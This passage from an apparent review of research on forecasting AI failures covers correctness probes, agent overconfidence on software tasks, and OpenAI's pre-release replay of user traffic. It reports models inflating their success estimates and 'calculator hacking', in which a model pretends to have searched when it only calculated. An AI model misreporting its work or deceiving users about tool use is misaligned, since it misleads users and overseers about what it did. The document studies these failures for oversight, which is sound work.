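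Programming is useful for studying this question because automated tests can check each program. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then judge whether each was correct. They trained classifiers to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict was right, then changed either the programming language or the benchmark. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

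They also tested a probe restricted to the part of the activations that controls the verdict. To find this part, they ran the model on two programs, copied some of the activations from the first run into the second, and adjusted what they copied until the second run produced the first run's verdict. When they trained this probe on one language and tested it on another, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.09 above that of the model's output confidence, compared with 0.11 above without the shift. It beat the best ordinary method by 0.04 on average. But no method was clearly best for gpt-oss, and none reliably predicted whether verdicts on a new benchmark were correct.

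Forecasts of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between benchmarks, mainly because they reflected how difficult the problems were. For example, if an easy problem and a hard one have equal numbers of programs, and 90% of the easy problem's programs pass but only 10% of the hard one's do, a score that only identifies the problem has an AUROC of 0.90 over all the programs. It cannot distinguish passing programs from failing ones for the same problem. Such a score could still help to forecast accuracy on a new mix of problems, but it would not help a developer choose between two solutions to the same problem.

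A high AUROC within one benchmark is weak evidence that a predictor will transfer to others. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicts success on held-out LiveCodeBench tasks with an AUROC of 0.88 before the model writes any code. Prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, but it would fail as a predictor on a benchmark where harder tasks don't have longer prompts.

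### Long agent tasks

An agent's forecast has to cover dozens of actions, any of which can go wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to real software projects. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or after reviewing the finished work. In another version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

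| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Forecasts made after the work were, on average, 34 to 55 points too high. Checking the outcomes of 100 random tasks would have given an estimate of the success rate that was off by about 4 points on average. The forecasts also only weakly distinguished successes from failures, and with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are too uncertain to show that reviewing the work made this worse.

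The bug search reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to known outcomes, reduced it to 0.01. But when confidence barely separates successes from failures, the fitted curve forecasts close to the overall success rate of 35% for almost every task. On a harder set of tasks, the forecasts would stay near 35% even though fewer attempts succeeded.

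More progress on a task does not reliably improve the forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. Only four models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than after the first action, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. When Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent assess unfinished work, confidence fell instead. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell for both successful and failed attempts.

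Feedback can correct a model's decisions without much improving its ranking of tasks by likelihood of success. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The earlier contracts were, in effect, labelled examples from the new population. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%.

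Neither study fitted a forecast on one set of tasks and tested it on another. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training an agent's confidence at each step to predict the final outcome. Reinforcement learning already runs several attempts at each task, so the success labels require no additional attempts. The paper reports reliable early signals in several environments. This result supports the training method, but demonstrating transfer would require a signal trained in one environment to work in another.

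### Replaying user traffic before release

Companies that already run a chatbot have a large sample of inputs much like those the next model will receive, which most of these experiments lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses such a sample. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, they repeat the grading on real traffic and compare the rates.

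This procedure has a grader label an unlabelled test sample, so the new model does not need to forecast its own failures. The procedure could also estimate an error rate, but only if the grader could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates of misbehaviour. The forecast was closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a statistical test found no overall advantage. Many of the rates had changed little between models, so assuming no change was often nearly right. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

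Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic as well as on GPT-5.2's. Both replays used the same model, so any difference between them comes from the change in conversations. Differences between the replay system and the real product caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

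For agents, the replay must also reproduce the tools' responses. In a test on employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate these responses. A GPT-5.4 judge, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network access.

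The small effect of changing conversations was measured on successive models in one series. Forecasts from replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. A much more capable model could change usage more. Suppose the rare inputs in the running example are long tasks that few people try with the current model. A perfect replay of old traffic would forecast a 7.5% error rate for the new model. If users then learn that it can often complete long tasks, and such tasks rise to 40% of requests, the error rate will be 15%.

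The developer can reweight the replies if the old sample contains some long tasks, but not if the new requests depend on a tool the old model lacked, because nobody has sent them yet. Replaying only the next reply also misses how users respond to the new model, although Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns. Replay can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.
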